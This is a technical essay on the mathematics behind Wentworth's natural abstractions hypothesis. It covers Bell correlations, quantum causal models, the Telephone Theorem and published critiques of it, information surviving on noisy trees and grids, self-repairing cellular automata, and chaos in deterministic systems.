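The random choices also have to be independent of λ. *Bell's go theorem* (2026) restates a theorem by Arthur Fine that any correlations that fit this graph could also come from a mixture of fixed plans. A plan specifies Alice's results A₀ and A₁ for her two choices, and Bob's results B₀ and B₁ for his. To score every time, they would need A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀ and A₁ ≠ B₁. The three equations make all four results the same, so A₁ and B₁ can't differ. Every plan therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of choices, so the average score can't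 exceed 75 per cent.

Quantum mechanics predicts a higher score. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (Wood and Spekkens, 2012) analyses a version in which Alice and Bob measure the spins of their particles along chosen directions. Their results match with probability cos²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two directions. Alice's two possible directions are at right angles to each other. Bob's are 45 degrees from hers in every combination except S = T = 1, where the angle is 135 degrees. Whichever directions they choose, they score with a probability of about 0.854. They therefore average about 854 points in 1,000 runs, compared with at most 750 for any plan. Experiments have confirmed that real particles exceed the classical limit.

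The torn banknote analogy can explain why two results always match when both people make the same measurement, but not how they score 854 points. The two results remain correlated even given a complete classical record of the pair's past, so no classical variable in that shared past can screen off one result from the other.

Yet Alice cannot use the pair to send Bob a message. His results are evenly split between the two outcomes whichever measurement she chooses, so they give him zero bits of information about her choice. More generally, by the no-signalling theorem, nothing done to one particle changes the statistics of measurements on a distant one. Operations on the two particles commute, so the commutator used to measure influence in the Lieb-Robinson bound is exactly zero. Locality therefore still limits what an intervention in one place can do elsewhere, even though correlations can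 exceed what a classical common cause allows.

### Can a classical graph be saved?

One could try to keep a classical causal graph by adding arrows to it. Alice's choice might influence Bob's result faster than light. Some hidden variable might influence the choices themselves, a proposal called superdeterminism. Or Alice's choice might influence the common cause backwards in time. Wood and Spekkens proved that all these explanations need fine-tuning, meaning that the model reproduces an observed independence only when its parameters have special values.

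Suppose Bob's result is 0 when Alice's choice agrees with a hidden coin and 1 when it doesn't. If the coin is fair, his result looks random whatever she chooses, so he can't detect her influence. But if the coin lands on 0 51 per cent of the time, Bob gets 0 with probability 0.51 when she chooses 0 and 0.49 when she chooses 1. If she repeated her choice over many runs, he could work out what it was, and she could send him messages faster than light.

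The proof starts from three observed facts. The two choices are independent of each other, Alice's result does not depend on Bob's choice, and Bob's result does not depend on Alice's choice. Without fine-tuning, no arrow or hidden common cause can connect the variables in any of these pairs. An arrow from Alice's result to Bob's is also impossible, because it would carry the effect of her choice to his result. Only a common cause can link the two results, which gives Bell's graph again, with its limit of 75 per cent. *Operational equivalence and causal structure* (2025) cites a 2018 theorem by Cavalcanti about a wider class of theories, those in which compatible measurements do not disturb each other. If such a theory allows scores above 75 per cent in this experiment, every classical causal model of it needs fine-tuning.

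How much this result matters depends on how bad fine-tuning is. Wood and Spekkens borrow a comparison from Judea Pearl. Someone who sees a chair infers that there is one chair, not two with the second hidden exactly behind the first. The inference is sensible but can be wrong, particularly if some process puts the second chair there. Antony Valentini has proposed such a process for the de Broglie-Bohm theory, in which a wave guides particles that have definite positions. The special distribution that hides the faster-than-light influences would arise in the same way as thermal equilibrium. Since no system reaches equilibrium perfectly in a finite time, small deviations could in principle carry signals, which conflicts with the view that no-signalling is a basic law. *Reproducing EPR correlations without superluminal signalling* (2025) accepts that models with backward causation also need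 fine-tuning, but argues that they are still worth exploring, perhaps mainly as a source of ideas about quantum measurement.

The core argument for natural abstractions gives us another reason to avoid such models. It uses the graph's arrows to infer what an observer can learn. If the influences along different arrows can cancel exactly, two variables may be independent even though one influences the other, and we can infer much less from the graph about where information goes.

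### Screening in quantum terms

Quantum causal models change the meaning of screening and keep the local graph. Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, consider a quantum system A that evolves into two systems B and C. In place of a table of probabilities, they describe the process by an operator ρ_BC|A. They call A the complete common cause if any additional source of noise influences only B or only C. They prove that this is possible exactly when

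ρ_BC|A = ρ_B|A × ρ_C|A,

which has the same form as the classical rule. It is also equivalent to saying that a quantum version of the mutual information between B and C, given A, is zero. An entangled pair that leaves its source meets the condition, because one part of A goes to each laboratory. The pair itself is then the common cause, and the model needs no fine-tuning to explain Bell correlations.

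In quantum systems, a complete common cause can include more than the system being copied. Suppose a machine measures a quantum bit and, depending on the result, prepares two systems that are both in state 0 or both in state 1. The original bit screens off the two copies from each other, just as a classical original would. Quantum Darwinism, a theory about how surroundings record the state of an object, concerns records of this kind. A machine can also copy the bit without measuring it, turning a superposition of 0 and 1 into a superposition of both systems in 0 and both in 1. Allen and colleagues find that, even given the original, the two outputs then share one bit of information. The blank system that receives the copy acts back on the original during the process, so it is also part of the common cause, and the two outputs are independent given both inputs.

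Barrett, Lorenz and Oreshkov (2019), in *Quantum Causal Models*, extend the rule from one common cause to whole networks. They show that a circuit in which quantum systems interact reversibly at definite points has a causal graph without loops. If each source of noise affects only one place in the graph, the process obeys a quantum version of the condition that classical causal graphs impose. The graph also shows which parts screen off which others, by the same rule as in the classical case, so Screening in this form is a theorem for a world made of local quantum interactions.

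Unlike a classical screen, a quantum screen is not a list of values that someone could know. Standard quantum theory has no joint probability distribution for a system and its own later states, and measuring the screen would generally disturb it. So the classical definition of a Markov blanket does not carry over without changes. Wood and Spekkens, who suggested the quantum approach, pointed out that it changes the rules of inference as well as the physics. In their view, it will fully explain Bell correlations only when someone shows why a rational agent should reason by the new rules.

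Observers can usually keep the classical rules for large objects. *Local Realism of Macroscopic Correlations* (Ramanathan, Paterek and colleagues, 2010) showed that a classical common cause can account for practically all correlations between measurements too coarse to reveal a system's full microscopic state. This is because Bell correlations are monogamous. If Alice's particle scores 85 per cent with one partner, it can score at most 65 per cent with another, so the average over both is no better than a classical plan can achieve. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) explains that when each site has many more particles than there are choices of measurement, averaging over them reduces the quantum excess enough to allow a classical explanation. A thermometer averages over far more particles than this requires. The detectors in a Bell experiment do not average, because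 each one turns the arrival of a single particle into an audible click. Observers who compare these clicks need the quantum form of Screening, even though the clicks are large-scale events.

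## What survives a long chain of noisy steps?

Heat from the toaster reaches the thermometer through one layer of air after another. If each layer depends on everything before it only through the layer just before it, the layers form a Markov chain. We write X₀ for the source, X₁ for the first layer, X₂ for the second and so on. The Telephone Theorem, which is the mathematics behind Loss and Conservation, describes what an observer at a distant layer can know about X₀.

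An observer who sees the whole of layer t, and knows how each layer affects the next, can work out how probable each possible state of the source is. The theorem uses this list of probabilities as its summary:

f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t).

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner state the theorem in two parts. First, the summary keeps everything the layer reveals about the source, so P(X₀ | X_t) = P(X₀ | f_t(X_t)). Such a summary is called a sufficient statistic for the source. Suppose the clerks who copy the coin slip pick blue or black ink at random. Heads is just as likely given a blue "H" as given a black "H", so f_t has the same value for both and leaves out the ink color.

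The second part is that f_t(X_t) converges in probability as t grows. For any fixed margin, the chance that the summary differs from its limit by more than that margin falls towards zero. Two observers far enough along the chain will therefore almost always reach nearly the same conclusions about the source.

### Why the summaries settle

The data processing inequality implies that the mutual information I(X₀; X_t) never increases from one layer to the next. Mutual information is also never negative, so if it starts finite, it must approach a limit. For any ε > 0, there is therefore a layer after which the total remaining loss is less than ε.

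Take a layer t beyond that point and a later layer s. The loss between them is

I(X₀; X_t) − I(X₀; X_s) = I(X₀; X_t | X_s).

The right-hand side is the information about X₀ that the earlier layer adds once the later one is known. The two sides are equal because X_s adds nothing once X_t is known, so the two layers together provide exactly I(X₀; X_t).

Imagine an observer who sees both layers. Their probabilities for the source are P(X₀ | X_t), since the later layer adds no information about the source to the earlier one. They are also very close to P(X₀ | X_s), since the earlier layer adds less than ε to the later one. So the two summaries must be close, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the difference. If ε is 0.01 bits, the probability of any statement about the source given one layer differs from its probability given the other by less than 6 percentage points on average.

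Leon Lang worked out the case with no loss at all in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, for variables with finitely many values. He proved that two neighbouring layers hold the same amount of information about X₀ exactly when there are functions f_t and f_{t+1} such that

f_t(X_t) = f_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) with probability 1,

and each function keeps everything its layer reveals about X₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. In the children's game, "dish" may turn into "fish" and then into something else. But if every player passes on a word of the same length as the one they heard, the last player knows the length of the first word.

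### One bit over a hundred steps

Let X₀ be a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1. Each layer copies the previous layer's bit but flips it with probability 0.01. After t steps, the correlation between the copy and the original is 0.98^t, where 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no connection.

| Steps | Chance that the copy matches | Correlation | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
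| 10 | 91% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 51% | 0.018 | 0.0002 |

Someone who guesses the original from the hundredth copy will still be right 57 per cent of the time, but that copy contains only about 1/79 of a bit of information about the original. Information fades faster than correlation because a weak correlation c corresponds to roughly 0.72 × c² bits. The correlation halves about every 34 steps, while the information falls to a quarter over the same interval.

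At the hundredth layer, f_t gives a probability of 56.6 per cent to the value the copy shows and 43.4 per cent to the other. Both figures approach 50 per cent at later layers. Distant observers end up agreeing about the source, as the theorem requires, but only because none of them knows anything about it.

We can add a second bit to each layer. It starts as a fair coin flip, and every step copies it exactly. The hundredth layer then holds 1.013 bits of information about the original pair, and this amount approaches one bit as the chain grows. A distant observer knows the second bit for certain but can only guess the first. Loss and Conservation describe this pattern, which appears here because we chose in advance which bit would be noisy.

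### The box of gas

Wentworth's physical example in *The Telephone Theorem* is a sealed box of gas, where each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules at one time. The molecules bounce around chaotically, which quickly magnifies quantum uncertainty about their motion. In his view, the only information that matters for long-term predictions is the information that deterministic constraints carry from one snapshot to the next. The energy of the gas, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, so these three numbers describe the gas. Wentworth treats temperature, density and pressure as an equivalent set, but two boxes of different sizes can have the same values for all three, so an observer would also need the volume. Wentworth would add any newly discovered constraint to the list. A mixture of helium and nitrogen, which don't react, needs a separate count for each gas.

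Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had pursued a similar idea before he studied Wentworth's work, explains the appeal of this example with a prediction problem. Suppose we want to know the velocity of one particular molecule after a long time. Someone with precise enough initial conditions and enough computing power could predict it by simulating every collision. Everyone else has to use the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, which depends on the average energy per molecule. For nitrogen at room temperature, the velocity in any given direction follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 300 metres per second. A slightly cleverer observer wouldn't find another quantity that narrows the curve. Even a superintelligence would need to know the energy, or something equivalent to it, unless it could simulate the whole box.

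Convergence would be easy to defend if all concepts were like energy in a gas. Even for a gas, though, the theorem does not by itself single out energy, particle number and volume. It would still hold if the molecules obeyed exact classical laws, but then each snapshot would determine the next, and the last snapshot would contain as much information about the first as the second snapshot does. To get down to three numbers, Wentworth needs chaos and some uncertainty, from any source, for the chaos to magnify.

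### Large summaries and inexact constraints

In an appendix to their review, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner think the notation f_t makes it easy to imagine a short, interpretable quantity like temperature. Writing P(X₀ | X_t) instead makes it clear that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If each layer is an exact copy of a million-bit file, the summary at every distance identifies the whole file. Even for a source of only 100 bits, the summary is a list of about 10³⁰ probabilities.

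Wentworth wrote that, by the theorem, distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary". Chan, Lang and Jenner quote this passage and say that, as far as they can tell, it is false. Wentworth has since conceded the point, so the claim that the summary is low-dimensional needs a separate argument.

They also warn against taking "deterministic constraint" too literally. In a 2021 update on his project, Wentworth wrote that only quantities that are "exactly equal between two parts of the system" can perfectly conserve information. Lang's proof shows that this is correct for two layers with exactly the same information. Over an infinite chain, though, information can survive even if f_t(X_t) and f_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) have zero probability of being equal at every layer.

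For example, suppose each clerk in a chain copies the coin slip more carefully than the one before. The first miscopies it one time in 8, the second one time in 18, the third one time in 32, and clerk number t with probability 1/(2(t + 1)²). An observer who reads the first copy can be 87.5 per cent sure of the original. This falls to 83.3 per cent for the second copy and 81.3 per cent for the third, and keeps falling towards 75 per cent without reaching it. No two neighbouring summaries are equal, yet about 0.19 bits of information about the original remain however long the chain is.

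Wentworth discusses inexact constraints in *The Telephone Theorem* as "the big loophole". He writes that an approximate constraint is good enough as long as the approximation improves at each step and becomes perfect in the limit. That condition is too weak. Suppose clerk number t errs with probability 1/(4t), so that the first errs one time in 4, the second one time in 8, and so on. Each clerk is more accurate than the last and their accuracy approaches 100 per cent, but the correlation with the original still falls to zero. Clerk 10,000 errs only once in 40,000 slips, and by then the correlation is about 0.006. When every error probability is below a half, a single bit partly survives only if the error probabilities along the whole chain have a finite sum. Wentworth's own example has many copies at each layer, and their average can last even when no single copy would.

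### Is the theorem a tautology?

Lang commented under *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological". In what he called an uncharitable summary, he reduced it to two statements. The first is that to predict X₀ from a layer, you only need the probabilities for X₀ given that layer. The second is that those probabilities eventually stop changing much, because the chain can't keep losing information forever. He added that tautologies can have an interesting structure and that he hadn't found the proof trivial.

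The first statement does follow directly from the definition of f_t. The second has more content, but it is also a special case of a textbook result, Lévy's downward theorem. The theorem implies that if an observer can see every layer from some point outwards and loses access to them one at a time, starting with the nearest, their probabilities for the source always converge. Soares makes a similar remark about the box of gas. He says that information that lasts for an arbitrarily long time is conserved, and that this is practically a definition of "conserved".

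An easily proved theorem can still be useful, so whether this one helps anyone find abstractions matters more than how easy it is to prove. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted a stronger claim, in which familiar quantities such as an average reading, a temperature or the length of a message replace the probability distributions. Lang had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system.

Wentworth argues that the theorem is useful because it narrows the form a summary can take. His earlier work allowed any conditional probability distribution, which is so general that an algorithm can hardly work with it. With the theorem, he could look for estimates of deterministic constraints, each a pair of functions whose values match on neighbouring layers. Such constraints are also easier to search for. For example, a physicist can discover that a gas conserves energy by comparing two successive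 snapshots, without calculating how the state of every molecule a year from now depends on its state today.

The local search works well for exact constraints but can mislead for approximate ones. A bit that flips one time in 100 looks nearly as stable over a single step as one that never flips, but after 200 steps it carries almost no information about its original value. A quantity that must cross more layers therefore has to be more stable.

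Wentworth regards the question of form as unfinished. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) presents the Telephone Theorem as an attempt to base concepts on the structure of the environment, and describes two results that the theorem does not provide but a more complete version might. The first is that information that travels a long way must take a certain form, at least approximately. The second is that this form factors cleanly, for example as a probability distribution that is a product of terms with only a few variables each.

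### One source, many targets

Lang noticed another gap between the theorem and Wentworth's use of it. In the theorem, the target is always X₀, and only the layer used to infer it varies. In his account of abstraction, Wentworth instead starts with something nearby, such as the toaster, and asks which facts about it are relevant to many different things far away.

Mutual information is symmetric, but f_t is a function of the distant layer, and summarising the toaster requires a function of the toaster. Different targets may also depend on different facts. For example, if a source of 1,000 bits sends a different bit perfectly in each of 1,000 directions, an observer in any one direction can learn only one bit, but a summary that serves every direction must keep all 1,000. Lang concluded that it is unclear whether we can discard any information about what is nearby if we want to predict arbitrary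 distant things.

In his later work on redundant information, Wentworth partly addresses this by looking for one summary of a whole system. Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch an argument that this summary would contain the limit of every chain of layers one could draw through the system. They did not formalise the argument, and they say they can't be sure it can be proved.

### Finitely many windows

Soares reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023, more than a year after long discussions with him. He liked the intuitions and the direction but thought the technical results were oversold. For example, *The Telephone Theorem* states that the abstractions people use are estimates of deterministic constraints in the systems around them. Soares had taken this to mean that Wentworth could trace the claim back to the mathematics, but could not find the connection when he looked.

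The theorems' reliance on infinity particularly bothered Soares. He looked most closely at a later theorem about the information that survives when someone repeatedly redraws variables at random given the values of the others. It requires infinitely many variables, and Soares constructed a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones. There are only finitely many windows in the world, so he did not see how such a theorem could explain the concept of a window. He had the same complaint about the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth replied that they had talked when he was most optimistic about how widely the mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

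The complaint is slightly too strong for the Telephone Theorem, because part of the proof holds for chains of any length. The total information lost along a chain can't exceed the information in the first layer. If the first layer holds one bit, at most 100 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more, so in a chain of a million steps, at least 999,900 must lose less than 0.01 bits.

This finite version is much less informative than it looks. A step may lose almost nothing because it preserves the information well or because there is hardly any left. The bit with a 1 per cent error rate has only about 30 steps that lose 0.01 bits or more, and the rest lose less because little information remains. We also can't tell where the large losses will occur. A chain could carry a bit perfectly for a million steps and lose it on the next one. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of the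 chain over which the information about the source stays roughly level, instead of studying what remains after infinitely many steps.

They also describe a newer version of the theorem, which Wentworth explained to them and which needs neither an infinite limit nor a chain. Suppose we remove n variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduces the information about some target Y. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy H(Y), so at least one removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 10,000 variables, that is a thousandth of a bit. Removing any other single variable at that step would have lost no more, so the variables present before that removal reveal almost as much about Y without any one of them.

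But there may be no information left. Let Y record whether the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips is odd or even. Removing one flip destroys all the information about Y, so later removals lose nothing more. Like the original theorem, the new version guarantees that the losses become small, but not that any information survives.

Soares thought that someone could probably repair the mathematics for finite systems, and said he would like to see it done, but he was less hopeful about what it would show. A window's width and tint are not conserved the way energy is, so a definition that covers windows has to be looser than exact conservation. Soares guessed that such a definition would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind pays attention to would depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives.

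## Does noise always erase what is not conserved?

In a single chain of clerks who all make errors at the same rate, every bit eventually disappears. Loss applies this to the world in general. But a layer of air or living tissue has many parts that can each hold a copy, and many bad copies together can preserve information that no single copy does.

Wentworth illustrates this with string. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one and throws the old one away. They then cut two pieces to match each of the new ones, and so on. Every cut has an independent error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A string in layer n comes from n cuts in a row, so its error has a variance of nσ², which grows without limit. The average length of the layer does much better. Layer k adds 2^k new errors, and averaging them leaves a variance of only σ²/2^k. After n layers, the error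 in the average has a variance of

σ² × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^n) = σ² × (1 − 1/2^n),

which never exceeds σ². If σ is 1 millimetre, a single string is typically off by about 4.5 millimetres after 20 rounds, but the average of all 1,048,576 strings is off by only 1 millimetre. If the original lengths vary by about 10 millimetres, a whole layer always holds at least 3.3 bits about the first string, however many rounds have passed.

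The Telephone Theorem covers this case, because the averages of neighbouring layers get closer and closer together. But nobody could predict this by examining the copying itself, since the millionth cut is as inaccurate as the first. The surviving information is also hard to recover. An observer with only m strings from layer n has an error variance of at least nσ²/m, however they weight the strings, so any fixed number of strings eventually becomes useless. This is a problem for Redundancy, because each observer would need an ever larger share of the layer.

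### Why bits have a threshold

Bits are less forgiving than lengths. Suppose each bit in a layer passes to two bits in the next, and each copy is wrong with probability p. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, proved a sharp result for trees of any shape. For this tree, someone who sees a whole layer can always do better than chance at guessing the original bit if

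2(1 − 2p)² > 1,

which means p below about 0.146. Above that value, the information falls to zero. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov had solved the case of regular trees in 1995, and showed that the bit also disappears exactly at the threshold.

The variance calculation for the strings shows where the threshold comes from. Write the two values of a bit as +1 and −1. A copy then has an expected value of only 1 − 2p times its parent's value, so the average of the layer shrinks by this factor at every step. To recover the original scale, the observer has to divide by (1 − 2p)^n, which magnifies the noise too. Layer k now adds a variance of

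(1 − (1 − 2p)²) / (2(1 − 2p)²)^k,

and the total stays finite only if 2(1 − 2p)² is greater than 1. Copying has to multiply the bits fast enough to make up for the shrinking signal.

A copied string has the same expected length as its parent, so its signal doesn't shrink and the example works for any σ. If every new string were 70 per cent as long as its parent, with errors of the same size, the corresponding number would be 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, which is below 1, and the original length would fade. At 75 per cent the number would be about 1.13, and the original length would survive. *Gaussian Broadcast on Grids* (Jiradilok and Mossel, 2024) cites earlier work that established the same threshold for bell-curve variables on trees in general.

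Below the threshold, branching preserves information that a chain would lose. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the last bit in a chain of 200 copies matches the original only 51 per cent of the time. On the tree, the bounds Evans and colleagues proved imply that an observer who sees a whole layer can guess the original correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, however deep the layer. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the observer can still be right at least 71 per cent of the time. But at 20 per cent, which is above the threshold, the million or so bits in layer 20 together carry less than 0.0015 bits of information about the original.

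### From trees to ordinary space

A tree that doubles at every step soon has too many branches to fit in ordinary space. After 100 steps it has about 10³⁰ branches, while the area of a shell grows only as the square of its radius. For trees in general, the "branching number" replaces the 2 in the threshold. This number is 1 for any tree whose layers grow only as a power of their depth, so such a tree loses the bit at any error rate above zero.

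In a real medium, though, paths merge as well as split. A cell that receives several copies can compare them, which might make up for there being fewer copies. *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2020) studies the simplest case. One bit starts at the corner of a grid, and layer k has k + 1 cells. Each cell away from the edges receives one bit from each of two neighbours in the previous layer, over links that flip a bit with probability p, and combines the two bits by a fixed rule.

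There are 16 rules for combining two bits. Some ignore an input and are easy to dismiss, and symmetry pairs up most of the others, which leaves four to examine. Makur and colleagues proved that the original bit disappears at every noise level if the rule is AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1) or exclusive-or (output 1 only if the inputs differ). For NAND, the opposite of AND, they reduced the problem to finding a certain kind of function, and found suitable ones by computer at every noise level they tried. They expect the bit to disappear under the fourth rule, logical implication, too, but did not work through it. Whatever the rule, the bit disappears if p is above 0.146. This number is the same as for the tree because both have 2^k paths to layer k, each of which carries at most (1 − 2p)^(2k) of the information.

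If each cell applies NAND to two randomly chosen cells in the previous layer, rather than neighbouring ones, the bit can survive at error rates up to about 0.089, even when the layers grow far more slowly than the grid's. The grid uses the same rule and its layers are no smaller, so if the conjecture about the grid is right, local wiring destroys the bit. Neighbouring cells on a grid share most of their ancestors and therefore many of their errors, so comparing them helps less.

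In three dimensions, Makur and colleagues conjecture that the bit can survive low noise if each cell takes the majority of three inputs. Jiradilok and Mossel study the same kind of grid with variables that follow a bell curve, and each cell averages its noisy inputs instead. The signal from a single source then fades in any number of dimensions. On the two-dimensional grid, when the noise on each link has the same variance as the source, the best possible estimate has a correlation of 0.39 with the source at layer 100 and 0.13 at layer 10,000.

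The starting values also matter. If every cell of an infinite first layer begins with the same value, a single cell can retain some information about that value forever, provided the layers have at least three dimensions. In one or two dimensions, no fixed-size block of cells can.

### Systems that repair themselves

The majority rule in three dimensions is closely related to a memory that works in flat grids over time. Suppose the cells of a grid all start as 0 or all start as 1, and each layer is now a snapshot of the whole grid. Noise keeps creating patches of wrong values, and the grid keeps its starting value only if the update rule removes them. Having each cell adopt the majority value among itself and its four neighbours doesn't always remove them. Even without noise, a square patch stays as it is, because a corner cell and its two neighbours in the patch make up three of the five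 votes. If the noise produces one value more often than the other, large patches of that value grow.

Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes Toom's rule, which avoids this problem. Each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. A patch of wrong cells fits inside a right-angled triangle whose long side faces north-east. The cells along that side have correct neighbours to the north and east, which outvote them, so the triangle loses a diagonal row at every step. A triangle with sides of 100 cells vanishes in about 100 steps. Low noise slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it, even if all the errors set cells to the same state.

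Toom proved that an infinite grid under this rule retains information about its starting value forever if the noise is low enough. Gács reports that simulations suggest an error rate of 0.06 per cell per step is low enough. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) derives explicit lower bounds on how much noise some rules of this kind can tolerate, and *Squeezing codes* (2025) uses Toom's theorem to prove that several other rules are robust memories. A finite grid always loses the information about its starting value eventually, but the time this takes grows exponentially with its size.

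No individual cell in such a grid is reliable, and no conservation law protects the value that most cells hold. The number of 1s changes constantly, and the rule keeps pushing it back. A list of conserved quantities would therefore omit the one fact about the past that the grid is certain to retain. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, under which no rule could recover information about the start from a complete snapshot that held none. The rule can repair errors because the correct cells still outnumber the wrong ones.

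A row of cells is much harder to protect. At the end of a long patch of 1s in a row of 0s, a cell's neighbours give no information about which side is the error, and under a majority rule the ends of the patch wander at random. Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* describes a construction that disproves an earlier conjecture that every noisy one-dimensional system of this kind must lose all information about its starting state. The cells form blocks, and each block behaves like one cell of a second, more reliable system. Those cells form blocks that simulate a third system, and so on without end. At each level the error probability is roughly the square of the one below, so one error in 1,000 becomes one in a million and then one in a trillion. The organisation of the blocks is also stored in the cells, so it needs constant repair too. Known versions need cells with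 very many states, and such a construction would be surprising in a row of atoms that nobody had arranged.

Gács points out that correcting an error is also irreversible and gives off heat. In a three-dimensional array that corrects itself, heat from the interior has to escape, which limits how large the array can be. A cold magnet can hold a bit without a steady flow of energy, but in the standard two-dimensional model even a slight bias towards one direction eventually erases the memory. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), researchers only partly understand how systems with local interactions can correct errors in general.

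DNA benefits from both branching and repair. Organisms leave several descendants, and biologists use the tree model to infer an ancestor's traits from living species, treating mutations as copying errors. Cells also proofread DNA as they copy it and fix much of the later damage. Without repair, a lineage that went a long time between splits could collect more mutations per branch than the threshold allows for inferring the ancestor's traits.

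### Information that one error can destroy

Noise can also erase information much faster than it does along a chain of copies. Suppose a third bit is the exclusive-or of two fair random bits. Either of the first two alone reveals nothing about the third, but together they determine it. With more such bits, the exclusive-or is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even, so losing a single bit is enough to hide it.

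Small errors in every bit are just as damaging. Suppose an observer reads 200 bits and gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time. The exclusive-or of the readings then holds only as much information about the exclusive-or of the true bits as a single bit keeps after 200 clerks with the same error rate copy it in turn, even though each of the observer's bits passes through noise only once.

Wentworth contrasts this with a network of earthquake sensors, which still works when one sensor fails because each detects the earthquake by itself. He conjectures that in large noisy systems, information held only in the relationships between many variables tends to disappear. He has proved that hiding some of the variables never increases this information on average, but he has not proved how much is lost.

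Some relationships survive noise much better than the exclusive-or. In *Information Flow on Trees*, Mossel and Peres (2003) constructed a way of copying symbols in which the second layer of a small tree reveals nothing about the root, yet information about the root survives at every depth if each symbol has enough copies. The method is related to Reed-Solomon codes, which protect data by spreading it over more symbols than it needs. Wentworth had suspected that whenever information survives without exact copying, an average of independent errors carries it, as with the strings. But Mossel and Peres point to cases in which the full arrangement of a deep layer still reveals something about the root, while counting how often each symbol occurs reveals practically nothing, so a plain average over the symbols can't carry the information.

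His guess may still be good for observers with imperfect instruments. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees is Determined by the Second Eigenvalue* (2004) proves that the threshold for information to survive however noisy the final readings are is the same as the threshold for simple counts. Below that threshold, an observer who reads each symbol badly enough cannot use the subtler patterns.

Whether a detail of the toaster reaches the far wall depends on how many copies of it leave the toaster, how noisy each step is and whether anything on the way corrects the errors, as well as on physics being local. Nothing in the air of a kitchen repairs a record of how one atom was moving, so Loss is a safe assumption there. It is much less safe for genomes and computer memories, which can preserve almost any sequence written into them.

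## Where do the probabilities come from if the laws are deterministic?

The chain of clerks loses information because the clerks make random errors, but classical mechanics has no randomness. In the sealed box of gas, each exact snapshot determines the next, and running the same laws backwards recovers the earlier ones, so no information is lost.

The same point holds for sets of states, by Liouville's theorem. Physicists represent the exact state of a gas as one point in phase space, which has an axis for every position and momentum coordinate. If every point in a region of phase space moves as the laws require, the region may stretch into long, thin threads, but its volume never changes. Similarly, an isolated quantum system evolves unitarily, so two different states never turn into the same one.

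Loss therefore requires something beyond the laws, either real randomness in nature or an observer who sees less than the exact state and has some way of assigning probabilities to the rest.

### What the observer fails to record

Filan put this problem to Wentworth in their AXRP interview. Wentworth had used billiard balls as an example of chaos. In his rough model, the error in a ball's path doubles with every collision, so a one-nanometre error grows to ten centimetres in about 27 collisions. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this growth by only ten collisions. In Heninger (2023), *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, and it grows from the size of an atom to the size of the disks on the table in 12 bounces.

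Filan asked why anyone in a deterministic world would have any error. Wentworth replied that the laws never map two states of the table to the same later state, but measurement maps many states to the same reading. For example, a person with a ruler gets the same result if a ball is moved a nanometre. Filan answered that he is a physical system too. If the balls' later positions depend on tiny details of their earlier ones, he argued, then the later positions are a very precise measurement of the starting state. He asked why his brain doesn't contain an equally precise one.

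A simple reversible system called the baker's map helps to settle this. Its state is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, written in binary as x = 0.b₁b₂b₃… and y = 0.c₁c₂c₃…. At each step, the first digit of x moves to the front of y:

x → 0.b₂b₃b₄…, y → 0.b₁c₁c₂…

This map doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so a small error in x doubles at each step. To work out the first 10 digits of x after t steps, we need the first 10 + t digits of the original x. But no digit ever disappears, and the map preserves area, as Liouville's theorem requires of real mechanics.

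Suppose an instrument shows only the first ten digits of each number. One observer reads it at the start and another reads it 20 steps later. The second observer sees digits 21 to 30 of the original x. Filan is right that this is an excellent measurement of the starting state, since the thirtieth digit corresponds to about one part in a billion. But the first observer saw none of those digits. If all the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two readings share no information. Someone who watched every step would learn one more digit of the original x each time, but would still have no way to predict the next.

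The result depends on the assumption about the digits. Suppose instead that the digits of x repeat every 20 places. After 20 steps x is back where it began, and the second observer reads its first ten digits perfectly. The map and the instrument are the same as before, so whether information gets lost must also depend on how probable the different starting states are.

Wentworth's last answer to Filan was that an observer is part of the universe and has far too few atoms to record the state of everything else. A human body has around 7 × 10²⁷ atoms and the Earth about 10⁵⁰, so to record the Earth's state alone, each atom in the body would have to store the states of more than 10²² others. Wentworth allowed for an exception if the rest of the universe had some extremely simple structure. Filan asked whether the universe hadn't started with low entropy, which would make its initial state easy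 to describe. Wentworth replied, "Not that I know of", and they moved on.

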